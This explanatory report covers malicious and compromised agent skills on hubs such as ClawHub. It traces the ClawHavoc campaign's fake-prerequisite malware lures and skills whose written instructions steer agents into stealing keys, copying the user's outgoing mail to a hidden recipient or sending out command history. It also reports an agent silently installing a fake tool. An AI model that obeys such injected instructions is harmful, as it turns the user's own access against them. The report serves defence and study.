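# Malicious and compromised skills in public agent skill repositories

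## What an agent skill is and how people get one

An agent skill is a folder of instructions in ordinary language, often with a few scripts, that gives an AI agent a new ability. People publish skills on open websites, much as programmers publish software packages, and anyone can download one in seconds. Since late January 2026, criminals have used these websites to distribute skills that steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Researchers have also shown that a skill can make an agent act against its user's interests using only written instructions.

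An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model take actions as well as generate text. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's core loop, in which the model interprets a request, invokes a capability such as running a command on the computer, and uses the result in its next round of reasoning. A chatbot can explain how to fill in a PDF form, but an agent such as Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic makes mainly for programmers, can open the file and fill it in.

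Such an agent has broad general knowledge but usually none about one company's invoice template or the quirks of an obscure program. Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025 to supply such knowledge, and released the format as an open standard on 18 December. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's and Google's coding agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, also support skills. The author of a harmful skill therefore doesn't have to target a single company's product.

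### What the folder holds

A skill is a folder that must contain a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and a description. The rest tells the agent what steps to follow, what to check and when to use particular tools. The format's site, Agent Skills, lists optional subfolders for scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF files. Its SKILL.md covers the general points and refers the agent to a second file, forms.md, for filling in forms. A Python script in the same folder extracts the form fields from a document.

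Many skills contain only text. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills and found that only about 12 to 16 percent of those from GitHub and two large listing sites included a script. The share was 44 percent on ClawHub, the official site for the OpenClaw agent. An antivirus program would therefore have no script file to examine in most shared skills.

### From a listing to a running script

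A user who wants a skill usually starts from a listing. On ClawHub, a skill's public record includes its versions, a changelog, and download and star counts, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, the hub's user guide. The record now also includes a summary of security scans. One command copies the skill's folder into the agent's workspace. Sites that only list skills require slightly more manual work. Skills Marketplace, better known as SkillsMP, tells visitors to copy the folder from GitHub into a directory where Claude Code looks for skills.

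Installing a skill may bring in more than its folder, because a skill can list other software that it needs. *Skills registry threat models* (2026) points out that a single installation can therefore run several package managers, the programs that fetch and install software components, from a list the user never read.

To find out which skills are available, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at the start of a session and leaves everything else on the disk. According to *Skills*, OpenClaw's own guide, each skill adds 97 characters to the model's prompt, plus the length of its name, description and file location, so a user can keep dozens available. A newly installed skill normally joins the list in the next session.

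When a request seems to match one of the descriptions, the agent opens that skill's SKILL.md and reads all of it into its context, the text available to the model as it works. The user need not mention the skill or even remember installing it. Anthropic advises authors to take particular care over the name and description because Claude uses them to decide what to load. A malicious author can also word the description to influence how often the agent opens the file.

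The agent then follows the instructions, opens further files if the task calls for them, and runs scripts. Anthropic's *Why use Skills* explains that a script's code never enters the model's context; only its output does. This saves space, and code gives more repeatable results than a model working out the answer each time. It also lets an agent run a program it has never read. If a script prints "Validation passed" but also does something else, the agent sees only that message.

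A skill can change after it is installed, so a user who read its SKILL.md carefully may later be running a version they haven't read. OpenClaw has a command that updates every installed skill at once. By default, OpenClaw also watches the skill folders and loads a changed SKILL.md at the agent's next turn.

### Sites that store skills and sites that point to them

Skill hubs, the public sites where people find skills, come in two kinds. ClawHub accepts uploads and stores the files itself. SkillsMP, skills.rest, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory link to folders in other people's repositories (public project folders) on GitHub, where most open-source programmers keep their work. SkillsMP and skills.rest build their lists mainly by crawling GitHub automatically, so they may list a skill that its author never submitted.

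| Hub | Where the files sit | Skills | Date | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | On the hub | 18,412 | 9 March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| skills.sh | GitHub | 86,800 | 9 March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| SkillsDirectory | GitHub | 36,109 | 9 March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | GitHub | 73,193 | January 2026 | Liu and colleagues |
| skills.rest | GitHub | 25,187 | January 2026 | Liu and colleagues |

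Adding these figures together could count some skills more than once, since a skill on GitHub can appear in several lists. The figures are also out of date. By mid-2026, *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Rivera, Appel and Paz, drew on 67,453 public skills from ClawHub alone, more than three times the March figure.

ClawHub can delete a bad skill's files, but a site that only points to GitHub can delete only its own entry, and the folder stays available to anyone who has the address. Entries on such sites also go out of date. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 entries whose skills were no longer in the repositories named.

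At the start of 2026, neither design did much to stop attackers. The security company Snyk found that publishing on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. ClawHub had no security review and no code signing, which would have let users verify who had published a file. Skills also did not run by default in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (OpenSourceMalware, 2026) reports no evidence of scanning on the hub. OpenSourceMalware's researchers found their first malicious skill within minutes, and many of the harmful commands were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md.

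SkillsMP left out repositories with fewer than two stars and scanned the rest for basic signs of quality. A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can add, so this requirement helped exclude abandoned projects more than malicious ones. The site told visitors to inspect the code themselves. Liu and colleagues concluded that neither SkillsMP nor skills.rest enforced any vetting.

In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every skill published on ClawHub. This is why published accounts of the hub seem to contradict each other. Holzbauer and colleagues describe the hub as it stood in March and say that it reviews uploads, but attackers in January faced no such review. Anyone whose GitHub account is old enough can still upload skills.

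### OpenClaw

Much of the early trouble involved OpenClaw, a free personal assistant by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. He first released it on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages, and it became widely known as Clawdbot. After Anthropic objected to that name's similarity to "Claude", Steinberger renamed the program Moltbot on 27 January 2026, then OpenClaw three days later. Reports from those weeks variously call it Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw. By the time of the last change, it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub and had drawn two million visitors in a week.

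OpenClaw is a program that runs on the user's own computer, uses a separate language model such as Claude or ChatGPT, and receives instructions through chat apps like WhatsApp and Telegram. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard recounts forwarding some voice memos to it for transcription. OpenClaw found transcription software on GitHub, downloaded and installed it, and saved the text in a document on his desktop. Other users had it send their email, manage their calendars and check them in for flights. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes OpenClaw as a program that runs permanently in the background, wakes at regular intervals, and can read files and operate the browser while its owner sleeps.

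All of this makes a personal agent a valuable target. A thief who breaks into an ordinary app gets only what that app holds, but *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious instructions in OpenClaw skills, observes that an OpenClaw user may have connected workplace chat, private documents, bank accounts and social media to a single program. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly said that the whole value of such agents "requires punching holes through every boundary we spent decades building". OpenClaw soon afterwards took him on as its lead security adviser. As in Béchard's transcription story, agents routinely fetch unknown software from the internet and run it, so a skill that asks for exactly that does not look out of place.

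The first reported wave of malicious uploads came in the same week as the two renamings. OpenSourceMalware dates the first 28 skills to 27–29 January 2026, and a much larger batch followed between 31 January and 2 February.

### Malicious, compromised and insecure skills

Many skills are dangerous even though nobody intended harm. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) separates skills with sloppy code, excessive permissions or passwords left in the files from those built to attack. An insecure skill is one in the first group. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working credentials in published skills, including some for databases and AI services. Anyone could copy these credentials, and the skill's author is the person most likely to be harmed.

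A malicious skill is one that its author built to act against the user. No scanner can observe that intent directly, so researchers have to infer it. Liu and colleagues call a skill malicious if it does at least one of a list of harmful things, such as collecting credentials without authorization or hiding functions that its description doesn't hint at, and does so in a way that points to deliberate abuse rather than a bug. Much of the disagreement about how many malicious skills exist comes from studies that apply a less demanding test. In this report, a skill is "flagged" if it only matches a suspicious pattern, and "confirmed" once its behavior or a human reviewer has shown it to be malicious.

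A compromised skill starts out legitimate, and an attacker alters it later. Sites that link to skills on GitHub are exposed to this because they keep listing a skill after its owner has abandoned the repository. Holzbauer and colleagues identified seven abandoned repositories that an outsider could take over. These supplied 121 listed skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations. Checking the original author's reputation would not protect a user after such a takeover, because someone else would control the repository.

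### Harm through code and harm through instructions

Attackers can put harmful content in either half of the folder. In a code-level attack, the damage is done by a script or program that is either included with the skill or downloaded. Liu and colleagues give the example of a skill called math-calculator, which is described as an arithmetic tool but has a script containing a reverse shell. A reverse shell is code that connects from the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The other common payload is an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, browser sessions, keys and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to the attacker.

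In an instruction-level attack, the agent does the damage itself by following instructions in the skill. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a language model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Attackers usually hide this text in web pages and emails, which an agent should treat only as information. A skill makes the attack easier because the agent opens SKILL.md to do what is written there. When Steinberger announced the name OpenClaw, he reminded users that prompt injection was "still an industry-wide unsolved problem".

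In the most common case from January, the text of a skill included instructions to install a supposedly required tool that was malware. Those skills count as code-level attacks because the program does the stealing, even though people run it because of the text.

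## What an installed skill can do: the permissions it inherits

A skill relies on the agent's access because it has no account, password or permissions of its own. When an agent runs a skill's script, the operating system treats the script as another program the agent started, so the script can usually do whatever the agent can. When the agent follows a skill's written instructions, it uses its own access. The damage a skill can cause therefore depends mostly on how the user set up the agent.

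Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that installing a skill gives it complete control over the agent's identity, including accounts where the agent is already logged in. This is roughly right for an agent that runs without restrictions. OpenClaw users can choose which skills an agent sees, but the project warns that this list does not limit what the agent can do through the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. OpenClaw also loads the keys that users have configured for their skills into the agent's own process for the length of a run, so that process holds keys for several skills at once.

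### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), described the underlying problem with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company let it write to any file there. That directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to overwrite that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing information.

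Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the company gave the compiler its extra permission. Blocking the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped people who had good reason to write there. The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have sent output there.

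*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". It compares this to a door that opens automatically for the right person, without a key. File access on Unix-like systems works this way. When a program tries to open a file, the system checks which account the program runs under but not what the file will be used for, so a weather script running under someone's account can open that person's tax return.

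An agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense because its authority comes from its user, but some of its instructions come from the stranger who wrote the skill. Instruction-level attacks closely match his example. The stranger can't read the user's email but the agent can, so the stranger uses the skill's text to get the agent to read it. A code-level attack is closer to what Hardy calls the companion problem, the Trojan horse, where a user runs a hostile program and so gives it their own authority.

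The confusion is harder to remove from an agent than from a compiler, because a language model receives the user's request, the skill and the results of earlier steps as one stream of text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text this way, and none kept one tool's working data separate from the next tool's. The paper concludes that the software around the model should enforce the limits, as an operating system does even when its user is tricked.

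### Authority needed, held and used

An agent's excess authority is everything it could do during a task that the task doesn't require. An honest, well-made skill doesn't use this excess, but a malicious skill can use any authority the agent holds while doing the task.

The computer security principle of least privilege, as Saltzer and Schroeder worded it in 1975, is that a program should use "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to skills. Following it means shrinking H until it is as close as possible to N.

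The actions a skill needs to take change with every request, which makes it difficult to judge whether an action is excessive. Wu and colleagues give the example of a skill that analyzes code repositories. If the user asks for a report that covers the computer's setup and goes to a shared server, collecting local settings and sending them out is justified. If the user only wants a local summary of risky changes, those actions are unnecessary. Wu and colleagues count a sensitive action as over-privileged if the request did not authorize it or if the task could be completed without it. They test the second condition by removing the action and running the skill again.

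By this test, Wu and colleagues found over-privileged behavior in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or 9.6 percent. One of their examples, deep-work, tracks and charts periods of concentrated work. It also has the agent send the report, network settings and the computer's command history to an outside Telegram account. The 9.6 percent includes skills by careless authors as well as hostile ones, so it isn't a rate of attacks.

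### A weather skill that stole keys

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes an OpenClaw skill named rankaj that had more access than it needed. Its stated purpose was to fetch weather data, and it did fetch real forecasts from Open-Meteo, a public weather service. But its JavaScript file also read .env, the file where OpenClaw users typically keep their keys for AI services and other platforms. The script bundled the contents of .env with the weather data and sent both to an address the attacker had set up on a public web service. VirusTotal notes that the traffic looked like an ordinary exchange with a web service. With the stolen keys, the attacker could run up charges on the victim's AI accounts.

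| | Needed for a forecast | Available through an unrestricted agent | Boundary that would have stopped the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The skill's own folder | .env and the user's other files | No reading outside the skill's folder |
| Network | Open-Meteo | Any address on the internet | Connections to Open-Meteo only |
| Keys | None of those in .env | Keys for AI services and other platforms | Keys stored where the agent can't read them |

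Any one of these boundaries would have stopped this script. A permission for internet access would have needed to name the allowed destinations. A yes-or-no permission would not have helped, because a weather skill has to go online.

*Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports a demonstration in which an instruction planted in a GitHub discussion returned to an agent through its saved conversation history. The agent had permission to read that history and to send Slack messages, but neither permission specified whether it could send the history over Slack. Each action on a list of permitted actions can therefore look reasonable while the combination allows a leak, unless the list also specifies which data may go where.

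### Attacks without a break-in

After getting a program onto someone's device, an attacker may still have to exploit a flaw to escape the program's restrictions and then obtain higher privileges. Liu and colleagues argue that skills remove both steps because they start with the user's own rights. In their view, this lets a beginner carry out attacks that would take considerable expertise on an Android phone.

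The data from Liu and colleagues partly support this. Of the 157 skills they confirmed as malicious, only 12 searched the file system for targets, and none scanned the network. But 85 of the 157 came from a single publisher, so these low numbers may partly reflect how one campaign operated. They also labeled 12 instances of privilege escalation, which attackers presumably still use because an ordinary user account lacks some of an administrator's powers. The attacker also still has to persuade someone to install the skill.

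Phones restrict apps more than agents restrict skills. Pirch and colleagues note that Android and iOS apps must declare the permissions they want, and that users must grant them before an app can reach certain data or features. A weather app can ask for the phone's location, but it can't simply open the files where another app keeps its passwords. Browser extensions are limited to the functions the browser offers them. This has not made extensions safe. Liu and colleagues cite research that found thousands of them secretly sending out user data.

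Remotely hosted tools keep a stranger's code off the user's computer. An agent can contact such a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for requests to outside programs. A weather tool on someone else's server would receive the name of a city and could not open .env itself, although its reply might still include instructions to send more data. This protection comes from the remote hosting, not from MCP, since people also run MCP servers on their own machines. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands does not restrict those servers.

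In OpenClaw, the header of SKILL.md can list the programs and keys that a skill requires, but OpenClaw uses the list only to decide whether to load the skill, not to restrict what the skill does afterwards. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* compares today's skill hubs to the phone and browser stores of a decade ago and proposes checking every skill's declared abilities against what its code and instructions do. Such a check can expose a false declaration before installation, but the agent's software must enforce limits to stop undeclared actions while the skill is running.

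### What a user approves

Many agents ask the user before they do something risky, but the user's approval often covers more than they have in mind. A user typically approves a command, and Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillGuard* that a single command may read files, change code, install software and contact outside services. Someone who let rankaj's script run to get a forecast would also have approved the theft.

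An approval can also remain in effect after the task that prompted it. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a Claude Code user can let a command-line tool contact a website once or "now and in the future". The lasting approval applies to the website, not to a particular skill, so if a user approves a file-sharing site for one skill's downloads, a script from another skill can later upload to it.

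People also stop reading approval prompts that appear constantly, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Pirch and colleagues add that users tend to grant too much access, and that malicious skills can exploit both habits. Some skills try to turn the prompts off. Researchers have separately tested how well commercial agents' prompts work.

SkillGuard is designed to narrow the approvals users give. Each skill comes with a list of permissions, and the user can allow an action once, allow it for the session or refuse it. Approval for a session keeps the original restrictions, such as a limit to one folder. Pan and colleagues tested the system on three agents, using 50 skills into which other researchers had inserted malicious instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 35.3 to 20.7 percent when the instruction blended in with the rest of the skill, and from 36.7 to 18.0 percent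 when it was obvious. With SkillGuard, OpenAI's Codex CLI completed 32 of 41 legitimate tasks, down from 40, while the other two agents did as well as before. The amount of text the models had to process rose by an average of 24.7 percent across the agents.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Pan and colleagues wrote the permission lists themselves from the clean versions of the skills, whereas a malicious author would write their own list and could openly request internet access. The test also automatically approved every declared request and blocked undeclared ones. Pan and colleagues call the measured protection a lower bound because a real user might refuse some declared requests, but that user might also approve an undeclared request that the test blocked.

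### Taking authority away, and what it costs

After describing rankaj, VirusTotal recommended running skills in isolated environments, blocking network access by default and replacing long-lived keys with ones that expire quickly. All of these measures reduce H, but they can also remove part of N, which stops the skill from working.

**Isolation.** OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in a sandbox, but as of June 2026 this was off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. The standard sandbox has a separate workspace, no network connection and no Node, the program that usually runs JavaScript files like rankaj's. These settings would have prevented the theft, but they would also have kept the skill from fetching a forecast. To use a legitimate weather skill written in JavaScript, a user would have to add Node and allow network access. The separate workspace would still protect the keys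 unless the user had given the sandbox access to the folder containing them.

By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands write only within the current project but read almost everything on the computer, so it depends on network limits to keep secrets from leaving. Anthropic says effective isolation needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out private keys, and without file limits, it could tamper with the system to regain network access. Some common programming tools, including Docker, don't work inside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it.

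Stricter isolation puts the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* describes a setup in which the agent can access only one project's files unless the user adds others. This suits programming, where a task may need only one project, but it works much less well for a personal assistant, because people want it to have access to their email, calendar and documents.

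A user who restricts network access can easily list the sites that a weather skill needs. An agent that does research on the open web has no such list, so its user must either answer frequent prompts or allow many sites. Allowing more sites gives an attacker more ways to send out stolen data. Anthropic warns that allowing even a broad, familiar site such as GitHub can let data out. Pirch and colleagues want the same limits on email, chat and shell commands as on web browsing, since an attacker will otherwise use whichever channel remains open.

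**Short-lived and hidden keys.** A key that expires within minutes and works for only one task is of little use to a thief. Docker (2026) instead hides the key in its own sandbox product, where a program outside the sandbox adds it to each request after the request leaves the agent. The agent never holds the key, so it can't leak it. A malicious skill could still use the account while the agent is running, because its requests would pass through the same program and get the key too. Somebody also has to set up and maintain these systems, and an assistant that works overnight needs new keys issued when nobody is there to approve them.

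Someone also has to work out N for each task, and agents have so far done this poorly. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites AuthBench, a study that found coding agents often left out permissions a task needed and included ones it didn't. Wu and colleagues instead rewrite the skill so that an excessive action runs only when the user's request calls for it. This cut the number of excessive actions by 88.56 percent and left every legitimate task in their evaluation working, but it only helps with actions their analysis has already found.

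Even an agent with only the permissions its task requires can do harm. An email skill needs permission to send email, and Liu and colleagues found one that told the agent to add a hidden recipient to outgoing messages. Limiting that skill to the user's mail server would not have prevented this.

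## Skills that get malware installed through fake setup steps

The first large attack on skill users hardly needed the agent's permissions. In late January and early February 2026, criminals uploaded hundreds of skills to ClawHub with a false setup step that required users to install another program, which was malware, before using the skill. The security company Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc in *ClawHavoc 341 malicious ClawedBot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026). Koi researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent audited all 2,857 skills then on the hub and found 341 malicious ones. They attributed 335 of these to a single campaign because the tactics were nearly identical.

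The attackers tricked users rather than exploiting a software flaw. They adapted ClickFix, a technique that spread worldwide from 2024, in which a web page convinces people to paste a command into their own computer to fix a made-up problem. In ClawHavoc, the made-up problem was a missing component.

### The listing and the false prerequisite

Victims usually found the skills through an ordinary search. Koi sorted the skills by advertised purpose and found that 111 were cryptocurrency tools, such as wallet trackers. Cryptocurrency owners are attractive targets because anyone who copies a wallet's private key can spend what the wallet holds. Another 57 skills were for summarizing or downloading YouTube videos, and 34 were for traders on Polymarket, a site for betting on events. The attackers also gave 29 skills names that copied or misspelled the name of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch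 users who made typing errors.

These listings had long, competent documentation. OpenSourceMalware found 500 to 700 lines in each skill of the first wave, and *ClawHavoc* (2026), by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, says a language model probably wrote it. Under "Prerequisites", the author claimed that the skill would not work without a utility called openclaw-agent and gave separate instructions for Windows and macOS. Some skills put this demand in a large warning box and repeated it in later sections, including troubleshooting.

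*From magic to malware* (Meller, 2026) describes a "Twitter" skill that used this lure and was the most downloaded skill on ClawHub when Meller came across it. It opened with a required dependency called openclaw-core and links labeled "here" and "this link". This would not have looked odd to a programmer, since much legitimate software requires other software to be installed first. Antiy's analysts argue that technical people were especially exposed because they are used to complicated setups for AI tools, while a novice might not even manage to open the terminal, the window for typed commands.

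A publisher called hightower6eu, who uploaded most of the campaign's skills, posted 28 copies of a skill called auto-updater, each with different random characters at the end of its name. The copies made people searching the repository more likely to find one. Anyone who compared the search results might have become suspicious, but a person who followed a link to a single listing would have seen only one copy.

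### From the outside page to the infostealer

The skill's folder never contained the malware. In the main version of the attack, the prerequisites linked Mac users to a page on glot.io, a code-sharing site, with a command to paste into the terminal. The readable part of the command included an official-looking web address, which in some versions belonged to Apple, but the computer only printed that address and never contacted it. The rest was a string in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain text that anyone can decode in seconds but hardly anyone can read at a glance.

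Unit 42 points out that the attackers could also replace the malware behind the outside page without changing the published skill. A user who checked the skill's version history would have seen no update.

Once somebody ran the line, the decoded command automatically fetched a script from the attackers' server. The script downloaded a program, removed the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files, and started the program. Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks new programs, doesn't examine files without that mark.

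Windows users had to do more themselves. Their link led to a ZIP file in a stranger's GitHub account. They had to download it, open it with a password printed in the skill, and run the program inside. The password kept automated scanners from seeing the contents. According to Koi, the program was a trojan that could record what the victim typed.

On a Mac, the last program installed was Atomic Stealer, or AMOS, an infostealer that its makers rent to other criminals for $500 to $1,000 a month. The security company Trend Micro examined two samples, which took documents from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, passwords from Apple's keychain, and saved data from 19 browsers, and also looked for cryptocurrency wallets. The malware packed everything into a ZIP file and uploaded it to the attackers.

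The malware did not collect .env files, for reasons Trend Micro could not determine, although the weather skill rankaj targeted the keys in them. The ClawHavoc attackers seem to have used skills mainly as a new way to deliver ordinary Mac malware, without adapting it much to target people who run agents.

OpenSourceMalware called the Mac program a new strain of NovaStealer, while Koi, VirusTotal, Antiy and Trend Micro identified it as AMOS. OpenSourceMalware's sample and one of Antiy's are both 521,440 bytes, so the firms may have used different names for the same malware.

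Deleting the skill would not have removed the malware it installed. Unit 42 found that some of the auto-updater skills also scheduled a recurring task that kept the connection to the attackers open after the skill was deleted.

### Whether the user or the agent ran the installer

Both people and agents may read SKILL.md, and researchers' accounts of the attack differ in who follows the fake prerequisite steps. Koi, OpenSourceMalware and Antiy mostly describe a person following the steps by hand, while Unit 42 and Trend Micro describe an agent that reads them and carries them out.

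Trend Micro tested OpenClaw with a skill that told readers to install a fake command-line tool from a website. With Claude Opus 4.5, OpenClaw detected the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, it either installed the tool silently or kept prompting the user to install it. Trend Micro doesn't report how many trials it ran, so the test doesn't establish how often either model would fail. It does show that some users could have been infected without copying a command themselves.

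An agent that isn't allowed to run commands can still help the attacker. Meller, writing for the password-manager company 1Password, worries that the agent might summarize a malicious prerequisite as "the standard install step". The user would then hear the instruction from an assistant they trust, after previously reading it only on a stranger's page.

Even if the agent followed every instruction, the final stage of the attack still involved the user. The Mac malware displayed a fake dialog box that asked for the computer's password. It also requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file browser, though Trend Micro notes that OpenClaw users might have already granted this. The password request gave careful users another reason for suspicion, because a tool for summarizing videos has no obvious need for the system password.

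### Why antivirus engines found the package clean

VirusTotal checks files with many antivirus engines at once. As of 2 February, it had analyzed 314 skills by hightower6eu, all of which it identified as malicious. Its researchers used one of them, called Yahoo Finance, to show what the engines miss. No engine flagged the skill's package, a ZIP file with almost no code in it.

The same engines did better with the files that the links led to. Several flagged the Windows program, and 16 flagged the final Mac program. The package from ClawHub contained directions for getting the malware rather than the malware itself. Antivirus engines look for harmful code, and a request to install something first is not code. Many legitimate manuals include such a request.

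VirusTotal did catch the skill with another tool, Code Insight, which uses the language model Gemini 3 Flash to read the whole skill and describe what would happen if someone followed it. The Yahoo Finance skill contained plenty of evidence, because its SKILL.md file contained instructions for users on both systems to download and run code from an untrusted source.

Attackers soon moved the encoded command from the skill to an external website, which left such tools less to detect. In February, after ClawHub had started sending uploads to VirusTotal, two accounts published 40 skills that worked this way. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight*, the only harmful part of each skill was a short notice, with a link, that the user must first install OpenClawCLI. The link led to a polished website for the "official" OpenClaw command-line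 tool, and the encoded command was on that site. A person reading the skill would have had only the unfamiliar link to question, and Trend Micro found that VirusTotal had labeled a skill of this kind benign.

All 40 skills depended on one website, which its host, Vercel, had taken offline by 9 February. After that, anyone who followed the instructions reached a dead link, at least until the attackers found another host.

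### Reconciling the counts

Published counts for these weeks differ by hundreds of skills. The firms counted on different days, and they didn't all count the same thing.

| Source | Count as of | Scope | Malicious skills | From hightower6eu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 | Not given |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | One publisher | 314 | 314 |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | Seven publishers | 386 | 354 |
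| Antiy | 5 February | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository | 1,184 | 677 |
| Koi | 16 February | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | 824 | Not given |

OpenSourceMalware's count of 386 skills may be the total for both waves. Its report presents the 386 as a second group, after 28 skills from 27–29 January, which would make 414 in all. But its breakdown of the 386 by publisher includes four skills from an account called aslaep123, and the four uploads it dates from that account were all in the first wave.

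Koi's count of 341 skills and OpenSourceMalware's 386 are close enough that their different dates could explain the gap, because new skills were still arriving. Antiy searched a historical repository that includes skills ClawHub had already taken down, and found 1,184, which is 798 more than OpenSourceMalware. Three accounts make up 773 of that difference. Antiy found 323 more skills from hightower6eu than OpenSourceMalware did, as well as 390 from sakaen736jih and 60 from moonshine-100rze, two accounts missing from OpenSourceMalware's list.

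Some later counts are lower, though. OpenSourceMalware attributed 16 skills to a publisher called jordanprater, while Antiy found 10. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* reports that the security company Acronis later found 334 skills from hightower6eu and 199 from sakaen736jih, about half of Antiy's count for each publisher. Antiy may have counted different versions of one skill as separate packages, but this is a guess.

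The firms also use the name ClawHavoc for different groups of skills. Koi used it only for the 335 skills with nearly identical tactics. It listed three skills with a fake "AuthTool" separately, even though their Mac version contacted the same server. OpenSourceMalware treated the AuthTool skills as the first wave of one campaign because of that shared server. Antiy's report on ClawHavoc also covers rankaj and a cryptocurrency tool with a reverse shell, neither of which needed a fake prerequisite, so it would be a mistake to cite 1,184 as the number of skills that used fake prerequisites.

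These are counts of uploads, many of which were copies. One account published 92 percent of the skills on OpenSourceMalware's list. Koi's second audit more than doubled its total of malicious skills and identified about 25 new kinds of disguise, including fake security scanners. But ClawHub had grown even faster, so the malicious share fell from about 12 percent to under 8.

### The same lure in May

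The method remained in use after the February publicity. On 17 May 2026, one account published two skills for users of TradingView, a site with price charts for traders. Both offered an AI assistant for macOS and had a prerequisite that led to a text-sharing page with an encoded command. Unit 42 found the delivery method structurally identical to ClawHavoc's. The server and the malware it delivered, a Mac infostealer called cluw, were new.

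By then ClawHub was screening uploads automatically. Its audit had passed one of the two skills and given no verdict on the other, although more than 300 skills had used the same pattern in the winter. After Unit 42 reported both skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the account.

The server and malware were new, so it is unclear who was responsible. The original criminals may have switched to them, or someone else may have copied a lure that several security firms had described in detail. Unit 42 found the original ClawHavoc server still in use more than three months after it was first disclosed, so at least part of the old operation had survived.

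### Victims and download counts

Nobody has published a reliable number of victims. Koi, VirusTotal, OpenSourceMalware and Trend Micro analyzed the malware in detail, but none of them names a victim or says how many computers it infected. OpenSourceMalware did report almost 7,000 ClawHub downloads of hightower6eu's skills, and Antiy found 14,285 downloads of 60 skills by moonshine-100rze that were still on ClawHub on 5 February.

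Downloading one of these skills led to an infection only if the user or their agent then followed the prerequisite step, fetched a second file and ran it. Some people surely stopped before doing so, and some of the downloads may have come from researchers.

ClawHub's download counter was also easy to cheat. In January, before he joined OpenClaw, Jamieson O'Reilly uploaded a harmless test skill called "What Would Elon Do". 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that he used a script to add 4,000 downloads to its count. He told The Stack (*A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot*) that ClawHub did not check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly. The ClawHavoc publishers could have inflated their counts the same way, though nobody has shown that they did.

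Until March, another flaw let anyone use a public function to raise a skill's download count without limit. Researchers at the security company Silverfort found the flaw and tested it, as their report *Hijacking trust* (2026) describes. They published a test skill for Outlook email and calendars and requested more than 20,000 downloads of it, which took it to the top of its category. Over the next six days, real users' agents ran the skill about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities. Each run sent Silverfort a username and a network name, which gave the researchers evidence that the skill had been executed and not just downloaded. The 3,900 runs could have come from far fewer people, since one person may use a calendar skill many times a day. OpenClaw fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report.

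False popularity misled an agent as well as people. When Silverfort's researchers asked their OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks, it chose their skill and said that the skill had the highest score. That score was based partly on ClawHub's download count.

ClawHub's download counts also cannot serve as an upper limit on the number of victims, because they would miss anyone who got a skill elsewhere. OpenSourceMalware found that many people copy a GitHub backup of the hub's skills, which still contained malicious ones that ClawHub had removed. Trend Micro also found copies on SkillsMP and skills.sh.

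## Working skills with harmful code inside, and counterfeits of popular ones

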